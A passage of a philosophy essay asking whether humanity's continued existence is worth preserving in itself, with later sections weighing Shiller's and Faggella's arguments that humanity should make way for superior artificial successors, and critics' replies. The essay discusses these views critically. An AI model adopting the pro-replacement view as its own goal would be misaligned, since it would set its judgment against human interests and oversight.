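In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) argues that, from an impersonal point of view, it does not matter exactly when humanity disappears. People want successors who will think about them and their work, which Lenman considers reasonable, but only as a local and personal concern. In Cohen's terms, this view allows personal but not particular valuing of humanity.

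It is hard to test which of them is right, because everyone who considers the question is human and so has a special relation to humanity, whereas a curator can consider a statue to which nobody has such a relation. The closest available test may be to imagine another civilisation. Suppose astronomers discovered that a gifted species on a distant planet had stopped having children ten million years ago, and that its last members had lived long and contented lives. Many people would probably think it a pity that the species had ended, although they had no relation to it. This would be some evidence for Frick, though they might be sorry only about the happy lives or the music that never came to be.

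### Generations that start from nothing

Finneron-Burns reports that Frick asks near the end of his paper what it would take for humanity to survive, and responds with a case instead of a definition. He imagines that human beings continue to exist, but as a series of separate generations. None of them knows that any earlier generation existed, so each has to start from scratch. He writes that the human species survives in this case, but "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost".

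If Frick is right, neither the species nor human nature can be all that we value, because both survive. But people who had to rediscover farming and medicine would have hard lives, and their hardship might be all that troubles us. Suppose instead that each generation quickly builds a civilisation as rich as the last, with its own poems and theorems, and that no trace of it remains afterwards. Since the generations have equally good lives and cultures, someone who cares only about the value in a culture has nothing to regret, but Cohen's conservative still regrets the loss of every poem.

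Even this regret might be about the poems and not about humanity. We can remove that reason for regret by supposing that every poem and theorem survives in a sealed vault that no later generation will ever find. Everything each generation made still exists, but nobody adds to what earlier generations did or argues with it. If something still seems missing, it is probably a single culture shared by the generations. The intuition is weaker in this version, and someone could explain it by saying that poems are meant to have readers. But this version best supports the idea of humanity as one continuing thing.

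### A forest and its trees

Finneron-Burns doubts that Frick has made clear what this continuing thing is. If humanity is all human beings taken together, there can be only one humanity, and it makes no sense to ask whether cherishing it commits us to wanting more instances of it. So Frick must mean that cherishing *humans* doesn't commit us to wanting more humans. But then we could respect the value of humans without creating new ones, and humanity would die out. Frick has confirmed to her that he doesn't intend this. If humanity is something beyond individual people, respecting it might not commit us to creating more of them, but Frick would need to explain how humanity could continue without new people.

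She also says that humanity is more like a forest than like the Sphinx, and this comparison suggests a way out. Trees die, so someone who wants a forest to last has to plant new trees in it, but doesn't have to plant another forest. Similarly, All Souls can survive only if it elects new Fellows from time to time. Someone who values the college therefore has a reason to want elections, but no reason to want twice as many Fellows. A college can be distinct from its Fellows even if it can't exist without any.

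Frick can say the same about humanity. We have a reason to create new people because they would continue something that already exists, but only until there are enough of them. The comparison also answers a worry that Pugh and colleagues raise about Cohen's thesis. They argue that only particular human beings exist, not an abstract "humanity", so it is unclear how the thesis could apply to people who do not exist yet. But a forest is not abstract, and it exists now even though next year's saplings do not.

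If humanity is a particular valuable thing, it is unclear how many people must survive to preserve it. Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population. The species still exists, but she doubts that this would much comfort people who worry about extinction. Similarly, two trees are not a forest, though there is no exact number at which a forest begins. Cohen can accept this kind of vagueness, since there is also no exact number of stones that masons can replace before a church becomes a different church.

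In the end Finneron-Burns does not reject the idea of a whole that is distinct from its members. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, and accepts that what is good for humanity can be bad for individual people. For example, people might have to give up meat, travel and washing machines to limit climate change and so reduce the risk of extinction. A forester who fells healthy trees to make a firebreak faces the same kind of conflict.

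Mogensen raises another problem for people who think that adding a happy person to the world is ethically neutral. They may like Frick's second answer because it gives them a reason to want humanity to survive without claiming that extra happy lives make the world better. But neutral additions can cancel out good things, just as the potter's neutral vase could cancel out the badness of chipping a statue. Humanity can survive only if billions of new people come to exist, so even if its survival is good in itself, the overall outcome may be no better than extinction. Frick could reply, as O'Brien does about the vase, that his claim is about what we have reason to do, not about which outcome is better. He would then have shown that we have a reason to sustain humanity, but not that its survival would make the world better.

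### The man with artificial parts

A forest can also change gradually until it is mostly trees of another kind. Cohen worried about this sort of change even in a single person, such as a man who slowly replaces his flesh with artificial parts. The man replaces only defective flesh, and the substitutes are perfect, but the flesh he is considering replacing includes some of his brain. Cohen calls this "ghastly" and expects us to agree.

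Particular valuing doesn't easily explain this reaction if the man survives. If he has perished, there should be at least a rough point at which he did, and Cohen doesn't say where it would be. Cohen himself explains the reaction by his idea of accepting the given. But most people are not appalled by a metal hip or a pacemaker, so he needs to explain why a man may replace his hip and not the rest. The brain may make the difference. A perfect substitute for a hip does everything we want from a hip, but it is much less obvious that a man with an artificial brain would think and feel as before.

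All of humanity's members are already replaced every century or so, as people die and others are born. Its continued existence must therefore depend on how the new people resemble the old ones and are connected to them. Mogensen suggests that a conservative would naturally define humanity by mental and physical similarity to people who exist now. Radically alien descendants would then not be part of humanity, even if every child along the way had been much like its parents.

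Pugh and colleagues ask whether a change is "organic", by which they mean roughly that it preserves continuity of form and function and does not break people's sense of a shared history. The move at All Souls from quills to typewriters and then to computers was organic, but turning the college's chapel into a gym would not be. They show that speed is the wrong test of whether a change is harmful. An incongruous glass tower in the middle of the main quad would spoil the college however slowly builders put it up, but electricians could wire the college discreetly in a week without doing it any harm.

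They also apply the idea to humanity. Average scores on intelligence tests have risen over several generations, and violence has declined over a much longer period, yet few people regret either change. But they think a conservative could object to altering the species so that every newborn was female, even if the outcome would be better. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has discussed this possibility.

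Organic change is a useful idea but hard to pin down. The man with artificial parts changes gradually, but Pugh and his co-authors suggest that his change is inorganic because the parts are synthetic. They admit they have not fully explained why this should matter. Without an explanation, people could call a change organic simply because they don't mind it.

Many small organic changes can also add up to a large one. If each generation were 1 per cent less envious than the one before, only about 5 per cent of our envy would remain after 300 generations. Under Cohen's thesis, each generation would have reason to preserve its own level of envy, but no reason to restore ours. If the benefit of each small reduction outweighed the bias, the reductions could continue until Cohen's package had lost one of its parts, without anyone acting against the thesis.

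### Enhancement that conserves

Pugh and colleagues conclude that Cohen's view offers no sweeping objection to human enhancement, partly because other values can outweigh the conservative bias. They report that Cohen thought justice always outweighs it. He also objected to unchosen inequalities, and nobody chooses their genes. Pugh and colleagues infer that he should have supported strong forms of genetic enhancement for people with fewer natural talents. This doesn't quite follow, because society could compensate those people in other ways. But if justice did require enhancement, Cohen could not oppose it merely by appealing to the value of human nature.

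Their more interesting reason is that some enhancements preserve what is valuable. They imagine Edward, whose father has died at 72, regretting the things he never did. Edward takes a drug that will give him another thirty years and stop his mind and body from declining. Just as an old building needs new stonework to survive, Edward may need new biological capacities to keep his memory, hearing and strength. If Cohen's conservative values Edward as a particular person, she should be pleased that he takes the drug.

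In another of their examples, Charles's pathological envy is wrecking his marriage to Charlotte. Therapy has failed, so he takes a drug that makes him less envious. He loses a trait that Cohen would have kept as part of who he is, but he does so to save a marriage that he and Charlotte both cherish. We often want people we love to change without wanting to replace them, as parents do when they bring up a child. Improving a thing therefore differs from replacing it, and Cohen's argument is against replacement.

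This distinction is clear in Charles's case because he exists both before and after he takes the drug. It is less clear when scientists edit an embryo's genes. The editing does not take envy away from an existing child or make an earlier child disappear. If the only valuable things are individual people, Cohen's thesis gives no reason to object to the editing. It can support an objection only if the editing also changes some larger valuable thing, such as humanity. But if humanity is a single thing that lasts through many generations, it can probably survive a lot of editing, just as All Souls survived typewriters. So the assumption Cohen needs to object to genetic enhancement also makes most genetic enhancement look like alteration rather than destruction.

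The philosopher John Danaher goes further and uses Cohen's view to argue for giving priority to biomedical enhancement. He thinks automation threatens three sources of value in our present way of life: work, government that ordinary people can understand, and personal achievement. For example, a hospital might replace its surgeons with more precise robots. Patients might do better, but the surgeons would lose work they had dedicated their lives to. If the hospital instead gave the surgeons drugs that steadied their hands and improved their concentration, it could get better results and keep its surgeons.

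A conservative may ask why we shouldn't resist both automation and enhancement drugs. Danaher agrees that this might be ideal but doubts that it is feasible, because automation is already built into economic and political life. A conservative could also object that enhancement is liable to go wrong, though this objection is closer to Burke than to Cohen. Browne and Clarke think opponents of enhancement exaggerate this danger, since controlled trials can detect many failures early and older methods of self-improvement, such as religion, have sometimes gone badly wrong too.

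A bigger question about Danaher's argument is what it would conserve. His conservative keeps a way of life by changing the people who live it, while Cohen's remarks about envy suggest keeping the people as they are. Both can appeal to the value of what exists, because they value different existing things. Danaher's proposal also aims to preserve certain kinds of value, such as the meaning people find in work. Somebody who cares about work only for its meaning would be content if surgeons gave up surgery for equally meaningful work. She would be conservative in Cohen's sense only if she cared about surgery as a particular human practice with its own history.

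### Is humanity valuable on the whole?

Even if humanity is a single thing, Cohen's thesis applies to it only if it has final value. Mogensen stresses that it must be valuable on the whole, not just in some respect, since Cohen denied that an unjust arrangement is worth conserving just because something about it is good. The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust humankind had "lost its worthy status", so its end would no longer be a special tragedy. Mogensen adds that human activity has driven other species to extinction at rates comparable to the great mass extinctions, losses that a conservative has particular reason to lament.

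How serious these charges are depends on what we think makes humanity valuable. If humanity is valuable because each person has a value that no crime can remove, it keeps that value despite even terrible crimes. If it is valuable for its culture and history, the crimes are part of that history, and we have to ask whether the rest is good enough to make the whole worth cherishing. Most people probably think it is, but it may not be.

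Suffering raises a similar problem. *Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo 2024) criticises views on which humanity's existence has value beyond the welfare of the people in it. Suppose this additional value is 50 units, and a thousand more people will live, each with a life worth either 1 or −1. If 480 of the lives are good and 520 are bad, total welfare is −40, but the additional value raises the total to 10. It would then be better for humanity to continue, even though its future would contain more bad than good for the people in it. Fanciullo finds this kind of result implausible and thinks defenders of the additional value can avoid it only by arbitrarily restricting when that value counts. A person might accept a slightly unhappy life to finish a novel, but here some people would have bad lives so that humanity could continue.

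*Human extinction and conditional value* (2025) points out that such attacks succeed against views on which humanity has its additional value whatever happens, but that many views on which that value depends on certain conditions can avoid them. Cohen's thesis already includes such a condition, because it protects only things that are valuable. A conservative can therefore say that humanity would no longer be worth preserving if its members' lives were bad enough. She would still have to say how bad they would have to be, and whether the value disappears all at once or fades as lives get worse.

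Humanity as a whole must also matter in a way that the value of its members doesn't explain. A good test is the choice between a hundred centuries of ten billion people each and one century of a trillion, because someone who values only individuals has no reason to prefer either. If we should still prefer the longer history, and not merely because it would produce better art or science, then how long humanity lasts matters in itself. Someone who is indifferent between the two can value every human being as a particular person, but Cohen's idea of valuing particular things gives them no reason to want a next generation.

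## Would the distinction justify keeping humanity if better beings could replace it?

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, by the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues that once we can design artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours and who use resources more efficiently, we should arrange for humanity to die out and leave the planet to them.

### The case for making way

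Shiller assumes that we will be able to build minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love and artistic insight. He also assumes that these minds needn't share our defects. Evolution shaped us to survive, not to be happy, so we ache as we age, want things we can't have, and treat each other cruelly.

His argument starts from a principle that many people accept, that it is wrong to gain a little for ourselves if future generations lose far more, even when our choice also affects who will exist. Suppose we go on burning coal, and people in 2200 live in a much hotter world. They can't complain that we made them worse off, because different people would have been born under another policy. If we still ought to stop, the reason seems to be that we shouldn't choose a future with less wellbeing over one with more. If so, we should also choose the future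 with more wellbeing when we would give up little to get it, and a planet of artificial creatures might have much more wellbeing.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. People would live out their lives, but each generation would have fewer human children than the last, or none. The last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He leaves open whether we would have a duty to replace ourselves this way, and says people may have a right to human children if they want them. But he thinks replacement would be the "good and decent thing" for our species to do.

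He admits that a critic could say our value is hard to replace. But the only thing he can see that we have and the successors would lack is being products of nature, and he thinks it arbitrary to give that so much weight. Anyone who values humanity only for the value in it has to find such a feature to answer him. Cohen's conservative can instead grant that the successors would have everything good about us and more of it, just as the *Eve* may be more beautiful than the *David* in every respect, and still think there is a reason to keep what we have.

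Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has expressed a similar view. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports a talk he gave in September 2025 at a New York symposium he had organised on AI that would be worthy to succeed us. People from several major AI companies attended. Faggella described consciousness as a flame and humanity as a torch that carries it. If AI could spread the flame much further than we can, he asked, shouldn't we let it? He thought we should not tie our moral hopes for ever to "23 chromosomes".

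A torch is what Cohen called a vessel of value. Nobody mourns an old torch after using it to light a brighter one. If humanity is like a torch, Faggella's question is easy to answer, but Cohen would deny the likeness because he thinks we should care about people and not only about the value they carry. The image also suggests that something passes from us to our successors, whereas our experiences would end and theirs would begin.

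### Successors as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, want artificial successors for almost the opposite reason. They hold that human beings collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should prevent our extinction. But climate change or a series of incurable viruses might push us towards extinction slowly enough for us to prepare. They argue that we should then build robots that learn our best characteristics by imitation, to save at least part of the value that would otherwise disappear.

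This plan would conserve some value but not the thing that has it, much as a museum might commission a copy of a fresco in a church that is sliding into the sea. Cohen's conservative can support making the copy, because doing so destroys nothing, but she won't think that it saves the fresco.

In a reply, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, the philosopher Alexandre Erler calls the proposal a form of insurance policy. He worries that it means accepting extinction too quickly, when the same effort might do more good if directed at avoiding the disaster. But he also thinks it could be irresponsible not to plan for the worst.

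Erler has a more basic doubt about what the policy would achieve. Lavazza and Vilaça want successors that are at least conscious or rational, which would include rational machines that feel nothing. Erler asks how many of us would want to live extra decades as a kind of sleepwalker, unaware of everything, even if we wrote superb novels in that state. He thinks few would, and he doubts that a world of brilliant but unconscious machines would have much value either.

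If the successors were conscious, and individual people could survive by turning into them, Erler would call the result a "benign" extinction. Since the people would survive, someone who valued only particular people would have nothing to regret, but someone who valued the species would have reason to regret its disappearance.

### Two ways for humanity to end

To test Cohen's distinction, suppose that our successors would be conscious and more valuable than we are. They could replace us either after someone killed everyone now alive, or after everyone freely decided to have no human children and the last people died in comfortable old age.

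| | Somebody kills everyone | People live out their lives and have no children |
|---|---|---|
| Valuing the value in humanity | Replace us if the gain exceeds the suffering and the lost years | Replace us if the gain exceeds the cost to the last generations |
| Particular valuing | A reason against for each person who would die, and another if humanity is itself a valuable thing | A reason against only if humanity is itself a valuable thing |
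| Personal valuing | A reason against for anyone who loves somebody | A reason against for people attached to humanity, or to projects that need human heirs |

We don't need Cohen's distinction to explain why killing humans to replace them with better beings would be wrong. Each victim would lose years of life she would have enjoyed, and she has a right not to be killed, however good her replacement. Shiller condemns the killing too. So our horror at it is no evidence for a bias in favour of existing things.

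The childless ending is a much better test because it shortens nobody's life, violates nobody's rights as long as people choose freely, and makes no unborn child suffer. If there is still something to regret, apart from any sadness among the last people, it must be the loss of humanity as a whole, and it is disputed whether humanity is the kind of thing whose loss can be regretted in itself.

Even if humanity is a particular thing worth keeping, no couple can end it by having no children. The reason to keep it going is therefore a reason for people together to make sure that enough of them have children. Similarly, All Souls College needs new Fellows, but no particular scholar has to apply.

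What we would lose also depends on what the successors are like. Vox describes a researcher at an AI company who said he could accept extinction, because AI has learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on. That would not comfort someone who cherishes the species. But if the valuable thing is our civilisation, he may have a point, since a civilisation can survive a change of members. Successors who read Aristotle, argued about him and wrote replies might be continuing something we began. If they only stored his works, they would be more like the generations who never open the vault of poems.

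We can separate attachment to our civilisation from attachment to human beings by imagining two worlds after the last human has died peacefully. Artificial heirs who grew up among us live in one, and equally admirable beings from a distant planet who have never heard of us live in the other. Many people would prefer the world with the heirs, which suggests that they care about the civilisation. Anyone who would still be sorry about that world, and not only because they wish it had more happy people in it, seems to care about human beings in particular.

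### Could extinction be bad for humanity itself?

On Nebel's theory, we have reason to preserve a thing worth caring about when preservation is good for it. Shiller says that replacement would greatly benefit future generations, but Nebel accepts the common view that existing can't be better for someone than never existing. If so, we have no reason to create either the successors or human children for their own sake, however good their lives would be. But if humanity is also worth caring about for its own sake, and would fare better by lasting longer, that could be enough to favour having human children.

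Shiller can reply that people in the hotter world of 2200 aren't worse off than they would have been either, yet we still have reason to protect the climate. Whatever explains that reason may also favour the successors. Nebel's theory allows such an explanation, because it offers only one sufficient ground for preserving things.

It is also hard to show that lasting longer would be good for humanity. When a woman dies at twenty, she misses most of an ordinary lifespan, but a species has no ordinary lifespan. In *A good exit*, the philosopher Toby Handfield quotes Lenman's remark that if human beings go on for countless millennia, the present will look like the childhood of our species, and if we disappear tomorrow, it will look like our old age.

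Handfield compares two possible histories of our species. In one, a population about the size of New York's lasts for a fairly short time. In the other, a population about the size of Swindon's lasts for much longer. We can pair off the lives in the two histories so that neither life in any pair is better than the other. Handfield sees no reason to prefer either history, or to say that humanity flourishes more in one.

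People who preferred a hundred centuries of human life to one crowded century will disagree. But some may have been thinking of what a long history makes possible, such as discoveries that build on earlier ones. Handfield's pairs are meant to remove any such advantage for people in the longer history. Any remaining preference for the longer history is probably rather weak. Nebel says that a friendship is better if it lasts longer, but the same two people enjoy a friendship throughout, while nobody enjoys the whole of human history.

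Scheffler's theory doesn't require humanity to have a good of its own. People who value humanity have a reason to keep it going because they are attached to it, and nobody can yet be attached to successors who have never existed. But attachments change, and the last humans in Shiller's scenario, who would bring up artificial offspring, might love them more than they had ever loved the idea of human descendants they would never meet.

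Handfield also reports Scheffler's claim that much of what we do would lose its value for us if nobody came after us. Beings that replaced us might also meet this need. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that artificial offspring could make our own lives more meaningful, and he connects this with a collective afterlife, meaning human-like lives that continue after we die. That would be a reason to have artificial offspring, but not to stop having human ones.

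### Taking our own side

Cohen's other reason to preserve human beings was that "they are us". The philosopher Bernard Williams defends a similar thought in *The Human Prejudice*. He denies that there is a cosmic point of view from which human beings matter a great deal, or very little. We matter to ourselves, and he sees no mistake in acting on that. For example, when we hear that people are in a burning building, we send help without asking whether they are clever or self-aware.

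Williams then imagines benevolent, reasonable visitors from another planet who know much more than we do about running a peaceful society. They offer to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some people would collaborate, while others would resist in the name of humanity. Now suppose the visitors study our history fairly and conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until they remove us. Williams thinks people who reject all loyalty to their species might have to agree. He thinks the only question left to ask people is, "Which side are you on?"

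Peter Singer answers that he is on the side that does what is right. In a passage quoted in Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), Singer says it is far-fetched to imagine that a fair judge could reach such a verdict, but that if one did, we should reject the instinct to favour our own species. Savulescu, another critic, says that self-interest could justify resistance. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether a morality without species loyalty could justify resistance. Self-interest gives even less justification for resisting the childless ending, where nobody's life is in danger. Savulescu concedes that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line".

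The Vox article answers Faggella much as Williams might have, by arguing that value is always value to someone and that we are valuable to ourselves. But the successors' lives would be valuable to them too. Even if we don't have to defer to the universe, it doesn't follow that only our own point of view counts. Cohen could not rely on this answer, because he thought that works of art are valuable independently of human beings. If he was right about that, it makes sense to suppose that other beings could be better than us, and to ask what we should do about it.

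Loyalty to one's own kind also has an ugly history. Williams points out that racists who have to defend themselves usually offer further reasons, such as false claims about intelligence, whereas people treat "it's a human being" as a reason that needs no support. He admits that our loyalty could still be a prejudice.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, look for a firmer basis. It may be permissible to save your brother from drowning rather than two strangers, but you couldn't justify saving one person rather than two by saying that he was of your own race. So we need to know which ties justify partiality. In *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, the same team draws on Hurka's account, which requires a shared history that has produced something good. A former SS soldier shares a history with his comrades,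 but it was evil, so it doesn't justify partiality towards them. A perfect clone of your wife would have all her good qualities but no history with you, so the account wouldn't justify partiality towards the clone.

This suits Cohen better than Williams. Pugh and colleagues observe that for Williams the fact that someone is human is a basic reason, whereas Cohen's personal valuing depends on a special relation. Humans do share a history in a loose sense, and it includes slave ships as well as vaccines and string quartets. But it isn't clear that Hurka's account favours human children over artificial ones. A newly made successor resembles the clone, since we have no history with it, but we have hardly any history with a newborn baby either. The baby does have a place in a family, but an artificial child might have one too if we had brought it up.

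The AI researcher Nina Panickssery defends humanity by comparing it to her family. She prefers her own relatives to random people with similar traits, and she similarly prefers her own species. She doesn't think others should prefer her family to theirs, but she expects nearly everyone to want to be free to prefer their own family, and to want humanity to survive.

Her comparison shows how a reason can apply to human beings without applying to an impartial observer. A mother has a special reason to pull her own son out of a river. A stranger can recognize her reason, and may think badly of her if she ignores it, but he has no special reason to save her son before another child. Similarly, an observer from another galaxy could judge that the successors would make the world better, and also that we would do nothing wrong by refusing to make way for them.

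The comparison is more convincing if humans are killed than if they stop having human children. If somebody replaced your children with better ones, you would lose the children you had, but nobody loses a relative when people stop having human children. The end of a family line is a closer parallel to that case. A childless couple who leave their farm to a capable neighbour may be sad that no child of theirs will work it, but few of us would call them disloyal.

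Panickssery also says that biology has hardwired her preference. That explains the preference but doesn't justify it, since the urge to hurt our rivals may be hardwired too. If the reason to keep humanity is only a preference, it doesn't apply to the AI researcher who told Vox that he was content for us to disappear. If the reason comes from his relation to humanity, it applies to him whatever he feels, just as a mother who doesn't care about her son still has a reason to save him.

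### When impartial reasons favour an end

Handfield thinks that the strongest reasons to prolong our species are partial, in that they come from each generation's own attachments and projects. He writes the wellbeing of generation i as

wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n),

where n is the number of generations there will ever be. The term pᵢ stands for private goods, which a generation produces and enjoys by itself, such as comfort and pleasure. The term sᵢ(n) stands for shared goods, which it gains when later generations carry on what it started. A last generation gains little or nothing of this kind, because its projects stop with it. Some generation has to be the last, so delay only passes this misfortune on to other people. But each generation can avoid it by having children.

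Handfield argues that impartial reasons will eventually favour humanity's end. The Earth will become too hot to live on long before the Sun swells and engulfs it in about five billion years. Moving to other stars would only delay the problem, because eventually there won't be enough usable energy anywhere. At some point, all future lives will be certain to be wretched. Suppose people at that time could raise their own wellbeing from 10 to 14 by having children to continue their work, but the children's lives would be so painful that it would be better if nobody lived them. The parents would have a partial reason to have children and an impartial reason not to.

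This conclusion doesn't support Shiller, because the reason to let humanity end is the misery of future people, not the arrival of better beings. Cohen's conservative can accept it, since she never thought the bias outweighed everything. She would still consider the end of humanity a loss, even if it was right to let it happen.

Handfield's formula creates a difficulty for anyone who hopes that partial reasons will favour human children over artificial ones. He says that shared goods depend on cultural continuity, and that heirs need not belong to our species. An unrelated species of aliens would not improve our wellbeing if it happened to achieve what we had hoped our descendants would achieve, but artificial heirs who took up our work could benefit us as much as human ones. If our shared goods would be worth 4 with either kind of heir, they give us no reason to prefer human children. If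 the artificial heirs would abandon half of our projects, we would have a partial reason worth 2 to prefer human children, but a large gain in the heirs' own wellbeing might easily outweigh it.

### Keeping humanity and creating successors

In Cohen's standard case, somebody destroys a statue for the sake of a *somewhat* better one, whereas Shiller's successors would have *significantly* better lives. The two philosophers could both be right, because there may be a reason to keep humanity that is too weak to justify refusing such a large improvement. Cohen didn't say how strong such a reason is, so his examples can't settle the matter.

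But Shiller's argument from resources leaves open the possibility that a smaller humanity could share the Earth with its successors. Suppose the Earth could support either ten billion people, each with a life worth 10, or twenty billion successors, each with a life worth 30. The totals are 100 billion and 600 billion, so a bias in favour of humanity would have to be worth more than 500 billion to justify keeping the whole Earth for ourselves. Now suppose that, over several generations, humanity shrinks to a hundred million people who use 1 per cent of the Earth's resources, and the successors use the rest. The total is 595 billion, only 5 billion less than the maximum. A bias worth 6 billion would justify this arrangement, but not a wholly human Earth.

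Shiller might not object much, since he allows that we could keep a token number of human beings in small communities for the sake of diversity. Whether that would satisfy a conservative depends on what she cherishes. A hundred million people could keep up their languages, universities and rivalries, while a few villages that the successors looked after, as we look after giant pandas, would preserve the species but perhaps not much of its civilisation.

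The bias is therefore a reason against losing humanity, and it counts against creating better beings only if creating them would lead to that loss. Faggella's own image suggests that it need not, since lighting a second torch doesn't put out the first. Accepting the given is the only one of Cohen's ideas that might count against creating successors even if humanity flourished beside them. Shiller says we could choose how long they live and could even give them gambling problems. This is fairly close to the attitude of mastery that Cohen found repugnant, though he didn't say which things we must refrain from designing.

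Once the successors exist, they bear value too, and Cohen's thesis gives as much reason to preserve them as to preserve us. If they are persons, they also have rights. Suppose humanity has died out, and the successors could bring it back from frozen embryos only by destroying some of themselves. Cohen's thesis gives them a reason not to destroy anyone, but no reason to restore what no longer exists. Nobody would have a personal reason to bring us back either, unless the successors thought of us as family and missed us.

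A conservative should think about this before anyone creates the successors. While they are only a plan, the bias favours humanity alone. Once there are twenty billion of them and they need land that people live on, it favours both sides, so she can no longer use it to settle the dispute. Personal valuing won't settle it either, because human beings could reasonably side with humanity and the successors with their own kind. Williams suggests that if we and his visitors were too different to live together, the best we could do might be a non-aggression pact. Agreeing on terms, or deciding against the project, would be much easier before the successors existed.

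The successors may one day face the same question. If they learn how to make beings better than themselves, Shiller's reasoning implies that they should let those beings replace them, and the same would apply to the beings who follow them. Shiller hopes the successors will be wise, caring and loyal. But loyal successors would probably be attached to their own species, and he treats our attachment to ours as a bias we should set aside.
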